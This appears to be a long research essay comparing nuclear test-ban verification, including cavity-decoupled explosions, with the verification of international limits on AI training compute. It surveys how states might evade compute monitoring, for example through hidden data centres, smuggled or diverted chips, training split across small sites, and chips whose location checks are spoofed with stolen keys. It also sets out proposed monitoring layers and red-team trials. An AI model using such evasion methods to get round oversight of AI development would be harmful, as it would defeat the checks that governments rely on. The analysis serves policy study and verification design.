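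The experiment also used radiotracers, radioactive substances that samplers can detect in tiny amounts. They can stand in for the radioactive gases of a nuclear test and show how quickly gas escapes from the chamber through cracks in the rock. The weather affects this escape because a fall in air pressure can draw gas out of the ground. The radiotracer work may prove to be the most useful part of the experiment, because earlier estimates of how often decoupled tests would leak relied mostly on experience with coupled tests.

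If NNSA has recordings of a coupled charge in the same rock, it can use the seismic data to measure the decoupling factor directly at each frequency. It can also check whether an explosion in a cavity produces the strong P-waves and weak S-waves that seismologists expect from coupled explosions. NORSAR found that pattern in the 2020 signal, so the result would help analysts judge how much weight to give the pattern as evidence.

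Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that NNSA experiments between 2021 and 2023 had already helped American analysts reinterpret their data on the 2020 event. That would explain why DiNanno's statements were so much more definite than earlier government reports.

The results will be hard to apply to Lop Nur. The tunnels in Area 12 run through volcanic tuff, which is softer and more porous than Lop Nur's granite, and a chemical charge is an imperfect substitute for a nuclear device. Even a precise decoupling factor for granite would only narrow the range of yields that fit the June 2020 signal, assuming a nuclear device in a cavity caused it.

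## Ways to evade AI compute monitoring and the evidence for each

Several research groups have proposed international limits on the computing power used to train an AI model. A government is unlikely to accept such a limit unless it can catch others breaking it, so it matters what a determined state could do unnoticed. The same question dominated the test-ban talks. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Daley thinks anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode.

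As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits or monitors the computing power used to train AI. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative said the Trump-Xi summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

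Because there is no agreement to break, the evidence about evasion has to come from related activities, such as chip smuggling and training runs that companies carried out openly.

### What monitors would measure

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them little by little until the model improves at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Each change takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total.

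Developers do these calculations on AI chips, specialised processors that perform many operations at once. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, though a large training run might get half of that. Developers put thousands of chips in a data centre, which supplies electricity, cooling and fast connections between them.

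These figures give a rough idea of how many chips a training run needs. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 26,000 chips

A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 260.

The strictest of the detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks building AI much smarter than people would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models used more than the ban would allow, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.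 Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of 10²² operations in two weeks but would need about four years for 10²⁴.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only much larger operations, using thousands of chips for several months. The working paper comes from RAND, where Albert Latter worked on the cavity theory. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Monitors who looked only for activity on this scale could therefore miss smaller runs that the stricter agreement would ban.

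Daley discusses a milder arrangement, in which the United States and China could carry out large training runs but would declare them in advance to avoid surprises. The arrangement would still require monitoring, because a state could fail to declare a run.

### How the checks would work

Most monitoring proposals start with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. These may be hard to detect, and a developer can spread training over several sites, but only a few companies make the chips.

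Monitors would compare suppliers' records of chips made and sold with the number they could locate, and investigate any gap. They would also have to find the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues point out that these chips remain a risk even when new production far exceeds them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

Inspectors could immediately start using simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. A more advanced method would have each chip prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from a chip less than 150 kilometres away. But a cheat who extracted the chip's secret digital key could have another machine answer in its place.

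Monitors who have found a chip still need to check what its owner does with it. One way is compute accounting, in which a data centre records its work and shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 H100s can do about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If monitors could verify 95 per cent of that, the rest would be about 2 × 10²⁴, twice the strict limit. They would have to verify more than 97 per cent to rule out a violation.

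Monitors could check the records by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues also suggest devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and an outside link that is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the group to take part in a larger training run.

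Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use external devices attached to them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

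They based these conclusions on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on trials of a complete system. They expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve many problems.

Whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

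### Undeclared data centres

A state could leave a data centre off the list it gives to inspectors. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today", but that this might change as governments recognise the strategic importance of advanced AI. Their judgement is informed speculation, since a well-hidden facility would leave little public evidence.

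Outsiders can find many large data centres that nobody is hiding. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* maps 96 of the largest AI sites, 76 operating and 20 under construction, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI. The map is incomplete. It also provides little evidence of how well monitors would find a disguised data centre, just as records of coupled nuclear tests provide little evidence of how well seismologists would detect decoupled ones.

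The difficulty of hiding AI chips depends heavily on how many there are. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment. The 26,000 chips needed for a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations would draw about 36 megawatts, as much as a town, and monitors might notice the power lines, cooling equipment or heat. The 260 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations would draw less than 0.4 megawatts, which a large office building could use, so a satellite image would be unlikely to reveal them.

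Scher and colleagues propose finding hidden sites through a combination of intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Chip tracking is another check, because the chips in a secret data centre would be missing from somebody's records.

This scenario threatens many other limits on AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that a company could get around almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

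### Diverted chips

Chip smuggling is the best-documented of these methods. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in violation of American export controls. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. Together they could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, 20 times the strict limit, though the buyers would first have to assemble them in one place or link several sites.

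The smugglers were evading export controls, which the United States had imposed without China's agreement. A treaty could make private smuggling harder by giving inspectors access to data centres in both countries and obliging both governments to stop it.

A government with its own chip factories could divert chips by under-reporting the factories' output, and customs officers would not see the missing chips. This way of breaking an AI agreement remains conjecture. Monitors would need access to the factories as well as to sales records. They could compare production with purchases of manufacturing equipment and materials, and use cameras or location checks to see whether declared chips later disappeared.

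Known smuggling cases cannot reveal how many chips monitors would miss, because they are the cases that somebody detected.

### Training split across smaller sites

A developer could also divide a large training run among several data centres, each too small to attract attention. The chips have to exchange model updates throughout the run, so slow connections between sites delay training. Developers can reduce the delay by having each site train independently for longer before the sites combine their results.

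Companies have already openly split large training runs across data centres. Google reported in December 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way, but it had its own fast network and no reason to conceal the traffic.

The American start-up Prime Intellect offered a closer, much smaller example in 2024. It trained a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers, using computers on three continents connected over the internet. The model learned from a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute at six operations per adjustable number per token:

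6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

That is about one-seventeenth of the strict limit and less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The run shows that distant computers can train a model together, but Prime Intellect publicised it, so it doesn't show that a state could do this secretly.

This method becomes harder to use as the run gets larger. Under the 16-chip rule, a three-month run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 17 unmonitored sites, even if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 1,600. Somebody would have to supply, connect and maintain all those sites without attracting attention.

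Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring even relatively small data centres, such as one with 5,000 chips, because they might contribute to a larger training run. In declared data centres, limits on outside connections are the most direct safeguard. Monitors could detect undeclared sites only by tracking chips, with help from intelligence and whistleblowers.

### Less compute for the same result

Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability. This weakens a fixed compute limit even if nobody hides anything.

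Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls 70-fold in

log 70 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.4 years

The 70-fold drop happens to match Sterling's decoupling factor, but the two effects differ. A cavity only hides an explosion, and each tester has to build one. Algorithmic progress continues to reduce the number of calculations needed, and it helps honest and dishonest developers alike.

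Scher and colleagues use a slower rate of threefold a year, at which a 70-fold reduction takes 3.9 years. The difference soon becomes large. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today and shows how many H100s it would take to reach it in three months.

| Years from now | Operations, if the need falls sixfold a year | H100s for three months | Operations, if the need falls threefold a year | H100s for three months |
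|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 10²⁶ | 26,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8,500 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 710 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 120 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 950 |

At the faster rate, the capability would fall below the strict limit within three years. The 16-chip rule would weaken too. Chips that now need four years for a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve the same result in three months after about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, or two and a half years at the slower one.

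Neither rate is fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A similar breakthrough could make a limit obsolete with little warning.

A strict agreement might also slow algorithmic improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether algorithms would have improved more slowly if companies had not been building so many data centres. If researchers need large experiments to find better methods, or if those methods save less compute in small runs, past rates of improvement would overstate what a secret project could achieve with a few hundred chips.

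Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provided new evidence in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan put most of the Claude models released that year below 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported. These models included some of the most capable of their time. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Claude models needed.

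California's 2025 AI safety law set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though Anthropic hid nothing.

Compute still matters despite these figures. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $110 million, or roughly 1 per cent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for things like experiments, other training runs and answering users' questions. Auditing a company's total use of chips, as Lifland suggests, would cover much more than a limit on individual runs.

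Another option is to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would account for better algorithms. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Monitors would also need access to the model, so they couldn't use this measure to find a secret one.

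### Where the proposals and their critics disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over what to do about better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They think probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough for governments to monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

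AI 2040's *Plan A* takes the opposite approach. In this scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The day after Kaplan's article came out, backslashN (2026) questioned whether this would be safe in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*. According to backslashN, the plan's reasoning is that publishing algorithms does little harm as long as monitors watch every group of computers large enough to exploit them. But if leading models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored computers could become dangerous much sooner. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes and that the pause would have to be shorter.

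Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covered only most of the year's Claude models, and the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods could cut this to a third, so a secret project would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Nesov is right that Kaplan's figures allow for this, but by the sixfold estimate a threefold saving takes only about seven months, so this is limited reassurance for anyone planning a pause of many years.

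Researchers also differ on whether monitoring could begin soon. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement at short notice by using more intrusive access, such as inspectors inside data centres, to make up for missing technology. Most of the methods they describe need years of development. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a post by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is less optimistic. It argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites until better tools let the centres reopen. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from several countries, including China, calls for more research and testing before the two governments settle on practical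 arrangements.

More intrusive access creates what Daley considers a central problem, because inspectors who learn enough to rule out cheating may also learn commercial or military secrets. If a government limits their access to protect those secrets, more doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better data analysis tools would not necessarily help, because inspectors could use them both to detect violations and to infer secrets from the same records. Baker and colleagues hope to ease the conflict with methods that confirm compliance without revealing models or code, but many of those methods don't exist yet.

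Daley also questions whether the leading country would want an agreement. If a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the country ahead would gain little from letting its rival monitor its progress. Scher and colleagues answer that a race could end in human extinction, in which case the winner would gain nothing. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to accept their proposal.

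## How to weigh an evasion scenario nobody has shown to work

A government deciding whether to sign an agreement can't wait for proof that a method of cheating works, because a successful cheat would hide the evidence and the method might never be tried. It has to decide how much weight to give the possibility of cheating, whether through a five-kiloton test in a salt cavity or a secret AI training run.

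Arms control specialists gave up on certainty long ago. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, wrote in the preface to a 1985 book on verification that "total certainty is unobtainable" and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. In the 1970s, American governments asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with the stricter "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspections, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. A 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal argued that an administration should admit when an agreement can't meet the stricter standard, but could still pursue the agreement if that served the national interest.

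Daley also treats the standard as a political choice. Technical work can still help a lot in sorting hypothetical scenarios, because some have far more evidence behind them than others.

The National Research Council lists several ways of hiding a nuclear test that it considers unlikely to succeed. One is to put carbon in the cavity to absorb energy, but very small American tests of this were unsuccessful. Another is to fire a series of explosions whose combined waves would look like an earthquake's. This was proposed when seismologists compared waves at only two periods, about 1 and 20 seconds, and it fails against digital recordings that cover a broad range of periods. A tester could also try to hide an explosion in the waves of a real earthquake, but might wait years for a large one nearby and would then have very little time to act.

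### Five questions

The disputes over nuclear tests and AI suggest five questions to ask about any such scenario. The list is a synthesis, and no single author sets it out as a method.

- At what scale has anyone shown that the mechanism works?
- How many other steps must also succeed, and does success at one make success at the others more likely?
- What would the cheat gain from a violation of that size?
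- How many times would the cheat have to do it?
- What would the same state do if there were no agreement?

Experiments and engineering can do much to answer the questions about scale and the other steps. It is largely a matter of military and political judgement how much a violation is worth and what would happen without an agreement. Three examples with invented percentages show how much the answers can change the overall risk.

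### Illustration 1: six steps that must all succeed

Suppose a secret test requires six things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or 26 per cent. The National Research Council's case against hidden tests has this form, though without the numbers. The arithmetic shows why a list of manageable obstacles can add up to a formidable one.

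It also depends heavily on the steps being independent, and a capable state's successes are not. Suppose instead that the state is equally likely to be skilled, with a 95 per cent chance at each step, or clumsy, with a 65 per cent chance. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance of succeeding at all six rises to

(0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.41

If a single cause decided every step, the figure would be 80 per cent.

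The estimate also depends on the length of the list. The council's appendix lists about 30 questions, of which roughly two dozen apply to a test in hard rock. If the chance of success on each of those were 80 per cent, the overall chance would be 0.5 per cent. But many of the questions overlap, and an analyst could get almost any answer by dividing the task into more or fewer steps. Multiplying the chances also assumes that any single failure would defeat the evasion, whereas a satellite image of unexplained digging might only raise suspicion.

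The same calculation works in favour of monitors who have several ways to catch a cheat. If each of the six layers of AI verification that Baker and colleagues propose had only a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, together they would catch 74 per cent of violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that no single method is foolproof but that several can make up for one another's gaps. This works less well if the methods share a weakness. For example, a security service that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can probably also prepare staff for interviews.

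### Illustration 2: the risk over five tests

Suppose monitors have a 20 per cent chance of catching each secret test. Over five tests, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67 per cent. This assumes that they get a fresh chance each time. If stations that miss the first test would miss the other four as well, the total stays at 20 per cent.

A real series would probably fall in between, because each test gives radioactive gas another chance to escape, while the stations and the rock stay the same.

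A state that needs only one test has an 80 per cent chance of not being caught on either assumption. The number of tests a state needs can therefore matter more than the quality of the seismometers.

### Nuclear tests in cavities

The evidence that a cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion by a factor of 70 comes from a 0.38-kiloton test. A hidden test of a few hundred tons in salt would need no extrapolation in yield, but a five-kiloton test would be 13 times as powerful as the one measured. Azgir doesn't show equally strong muffling at higher yields because its cavity was undersized, and there is no comparable nuclear result for hard rock. On the question of muffling alone, a claim about 300 tons in salt deserves far more weight than a claim about five kilotons in granite.

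The other steps include digging the cavity, containing the gas, predicting the yield and keeping the secret. For Russia or the United States, which have both carried out decoupled tests, success at one step probably makes success at the others more likely, so multiplying separate probabilities would understate the risk of successful evasion. A country with no testing experience would have a lower chance of success at each step.

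Those two answers point towards small tests by experienced countries. The question of gain narrows the range further, because developing a new thermonuclear design generally requires tests of more than a kiloton. The tests that are easiest to hide are therefore the least useful for developing a new weapon. An established nuclear power checking a repaired or slightly modified warhead is an exception, because it might need only one explosion, and Illustration 2 provides little reassurance in that case.

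A country that evaded a test ban could learn more by testing openly if there were no treaty, but this comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's value. The major nuclear powers have refrained from open testing since 1996 even though the CTBT is not in force. If that restraint would continue anyway, the treaty's main benefits are inspections and a firmer legal commitment, which are worth less than preventing a return to full-scale tests.

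### Hidden training runs

For AI, parts of the evasion scenario have happened separately. Smugglers have moved thousands of chips, and companies have openly trained models across distant sites. But nobody has publicly shown that a state can assemble a large cluster in secret and complete a forbidden training run on it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the chance of finding a data centre falls as it gets smaller. It concludes that monitors could find most sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody tried to hide them. The evidence for this threshold is one open-source program that searches satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in its sample drawing more than 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

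Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They say deliberate concealment has not been studied enough. Scher and colleagues propose a strict limit that 10,000 H100s could exceed 39 times over in 90 days. A search for buildings could therefore miss violations far above that limit, and monitors would have to rely on tracking chips.

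Counting chips at least puts a rough limit on the size of a hidden AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would be the most a hidden cluster could contain. That limit is very high, and many of the missing chips may be scattered among ordinary owners, but nobody could make a similar count of places to dig a cavity for a nuclear test.

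Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, show how to assess the remaining steps for a scenario that nobody has tried. They considered construction, power, cooling, connections, repairs and detection separately. Power and cooling looked manageable, but hands-on repairs were a severe obstacle that only a rich state willing to accept high costs and delays could overcome. They concluded that the sea was a comparatively unlikely place to hide a large training run, though some risk remained.

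The word "comparatively" matters because the comparison was with underground sites and disguised buildings on land. A cheat can choose the easiest method, so ruling out a difficult one may barely reduce the total risk. Likewise, showing that a five-kiloton decoupled test in granite is impractical does little to reassure anyone worried about a 300-ton one in salt.

It is much less clear what a state would gain from a hidden training run than from a nuclear test. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training compute because, they say, nobody knows how much would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Some existing models already exceed that limit, so a secret run slightly over it might produce nothing better than a model anyone can download, unless better algorithms had made the same compute more productive. A run a hundred times larger could produce something better.

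### How many chances a training run gives monitors

A nuclear explosion is over in an instant, while a large training run draws power for months. Most of those extra days don't give monitors a new chance to find it, since a building that looks like a warehouse on the first day will probably still look like one on the sixtieth. New chances come from things that change, such as deliveries, construction work, new staff, repairs and short-notice inspections.

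Repairs are the easiest of these to estimate. Teague and colleagues cite the record of one of Meta's Llama 3 training runs, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips and the length of the run, the expected totals for a 90-day run are:

| Training compute | H100s needed | Expected interruptions |
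|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 260 | about 11 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 26,000 | about 1,100 |

Outsiders can't see when a run is interrupted, and software can restart it after many kinds of failure without an engineer. But somebody has to replace broken parts, so a large run needs more spares and more people who know about it. On this estimate, a large run resembles a series of nuclear tests, while a small one is closer to a single test.

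An evasion scenario also has to account for the work before and after the run. A project that invents its own methods needs many experiments, each using chips and staff, whereas one that copies published methods might get by with few. Once trained, the model has to run on chips to be of any use. The measurements from a nuclear test fit in a briefcase, but a state that wants thousands of copies of a model working at once needs a large cluster for as long as it uses them.

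These later opportunities may come too late. Daley points out that an agreement that detects a training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Monitors with an independent 20 per cent chance each month of finding a three-month run would find it before it ended 49 per cent of the time, but would find it in the first month only 20 per cent of the time. A government that learns of a secret nuclear test afterwards usually has longer to respond, because the other side still has to build and deploy the weapon.

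MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, is much more confident. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret". This need not contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, who ask what searches can find when a site is already hidden, while MIRI assumes that all its methods operate together. Neither conclusion rests on a trial in which somebody tried to hide a run.

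### Illustration 3: what silence shows

Suppose a government believes there is a 5 per cent chance that another state is cheating, and its monitors report nothing. Let p be the original belief and d the chance that the monitors would detect cheating if it were happening. If they never raise false alarms, the new belief is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With a 90 per cent chance of detection, this gives 0.005 ÷ 0.955, or about 0.5 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance, it gives 0.04 ÷ 0.99, or about 4 per cent. The table also covers governments that start out more suspicious.

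| Belief before monitoring | After silence, if monitors would detect 90% of cheating | After silence, if they would detect 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% | 44% |

Cavity decoupling lowers d, the chance that monitoring detects a violation. According to the National Research Council's figures for 2007, the main stations of the International Monitoring System had roughly a 10 per cent chance of detecting a fully decoupled 2.5-kiloton test in salt. If those stations detected nothing, that alone would reduce a 5 per cent suspicion of such a test only to about 4.5 per cent. Nobody has measured d for hidden AI training runs.

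The table also helps to explain why better monitoring does so little to end these arguments. A sceptic who starts at 50 per cent is still more suspicious with excellent monitoring than a supporter who starts at 5 per cent is with no monitoring.

False alarms make matters worse. Suppose the monitors detect 90 per cent of cheating but also raise an alarm 5 per cent of the time when the state is honest. An alarm would then raise an initial 5 per cent suspicion of cheating to only about 49 per cent, so roughly half of all alarms would be false. The CIA raised a false alarm of this kind in 1997 over an earthquake in the Kara Sea. More sensitive monitors help much less if they can't identify what they detect.

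The starting belief also depends on the monitoring, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Good monitoring can therefore reduce the risk before it detects anything.

### The worst case with and without an agreement

Sceptics of agreements say that verification has to cope with the worst plausible case. They have good reason, since a state that decides to cheat will use its best method and its best people. Supporters of AI agreements often accept this. Scher and Thiergart, for example, assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state that would hide its work, perhaps by spreading a run over many sites.

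The argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear tests, because a single hidden training run might do lasting damage. It might give a state a lead that others could never close or produce a system that nobody could control, and catching a second violation would then be too late. A single secret nuclear test would not overturn the balance between countries that already have large arsenals.

Supporters reply that an untested scenario can be used to block any agreement. Daley thinks the advantage lies with whoever can "describe every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable", and expects some demands for better monitoring to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Proposing a scenario also takes much less time than testing it. Albert Latter worked out his first estimate in weeks, but nearly eight years passed before the Sterling explosion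 gave a measured decoupling factor for a nuclear device.

Supporters also want to compare the risk of cheating with the risk of unrestrained competition. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, could expose sensitive information and might create openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they fear human extinction, so a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely would weigh the drawbacks differently.

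Worst-case reasoning should apply to both sides of this comparison. If one hidden run could be catastrophic, so could any of the many runs that states and companies would carry out openly without an agreement. Whether this answers the sceptic depends on the source of the danger. If the danger is AI itself, because nobody can reliably control it, then reducing many large runs to one or two secret ones lowers the risk. If the main danger is a rival gaining a permanent advantage, an agreement could make things worse by holding back the honest side while the other catches up. People who disagree about AI monitoring may be disagreeing about which of these dangers matters more, and better detection would not settle that.

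### Burden of proof

Nuclear safeguards put much of the burden on the state under inspection. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), most states must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check the accounts. A state that can't explain a gap has a problem even if nobody can say where the material went. Baker and colleagues add that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, other parties can presume that a state has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate. An AI agreement could adopt the same presumption or make refusal a violation.

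This works only for chips and data centres that monitors know about, because an honest state can't prove that it has no secret data centre. Demanding such proof would make every agreement fail.

It would be fairer for both sides of the domestic debate to share the burden of proof. Anyone who proposes an evasion scenario should describe it precisely enough to test, including its size, the resources it needs and the traces it would leave. Anyone who proposes an agreement should then estimate how likely monitors are to detect such a test, and how soon. The further a claim goes beyond what anyone has demonstrated, the more evidence it should need. In 1999, a senator warning about muffled tests of a few hundred tons could have cited the Sterling test, but one warning about 70 kilotons should have explained how anyone would dig the cavity.

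This rule shouldn't require a full demonstration, because some scenarios are illegal or dangerous to try. If a single success would be disastrous, weaker evidence should justify precautions. But rejecting the agreement is only one possible precaution; others include an extra inspection or a lower limit on chips.

Governments also need to know how they will respond if they detect a violation. Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* describes effective responses to violations as probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. Even a 90 per cent chance of detection does little to deter a state that expects no response.

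### What early trials could settle

Some evasion scenarios are easy to test without setting off a nuclear bomb. One involved hiding a nuclear explosion behind a large mine blast. According to the National Research Council, researchers added together recordings of mine blasts and of single explosions, then applied the usual identification methods to the result. A 1993 study by Smith found that the hidden charge should be no more than 10 per cent of the total explosive. For the largest routine mine blasts, the council calculates that this would allow a coupled test of about 20 to 60 tons, although its summary gives the limit as a few hundred tons or less. The experiment didn't produce an agreed limit, but it greatly narrowed the plausible range.

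Writers on AI have looked for larger precedents in nuclear arms control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged test-site measurements in 1988. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the same experiment, along with Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. Daley prefers the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the CTBT's monitoring system. AI is changing too fast for a programme that long, so Daley recommends short testing cycles that begin before governments have fixed their positions.

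*Verification methods for international AI agreements* and Baker and colleagues both call for red teaming, in which one group tries to cheat and another tries to catch it. Daley suggests rules that would make the results harder to dismiss. Both sides would agree beforehand on what the cheater can do, disclose who is paying, let independent teams repeat the work and publish the uncertainty. The methods might have to stay secret, since a detailed account of a successful evasion would show others how to repeat it.

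A trial inside a cooperating data centre would be the easiest to arrange. One team could disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work, and auditors who didn't know which job it was could try to find it. Figures for how well audits catch cheating currently come mostly from analysis. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies' own reports of their chip use would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

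Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to making AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent, and an error of that size would not hide the change. But if the error is 6 per cent of all chip time, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s could conceal about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than twice Scher and colleagues' strict limit.

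*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked and trust. Trials could show whether that equipment works, but they would provide little evidence about undeclared sites.

Testing the search for hidden sites would be harder and probably more valuable. A government could place chips in some of its own buildings and ask a separate agency to find them. If a team successfully hid a cluster, that would show that the scenario works at that scale, but a failure would be weaker evidence against the scenario because the team might have had less money, time and secrecy than a determined state.

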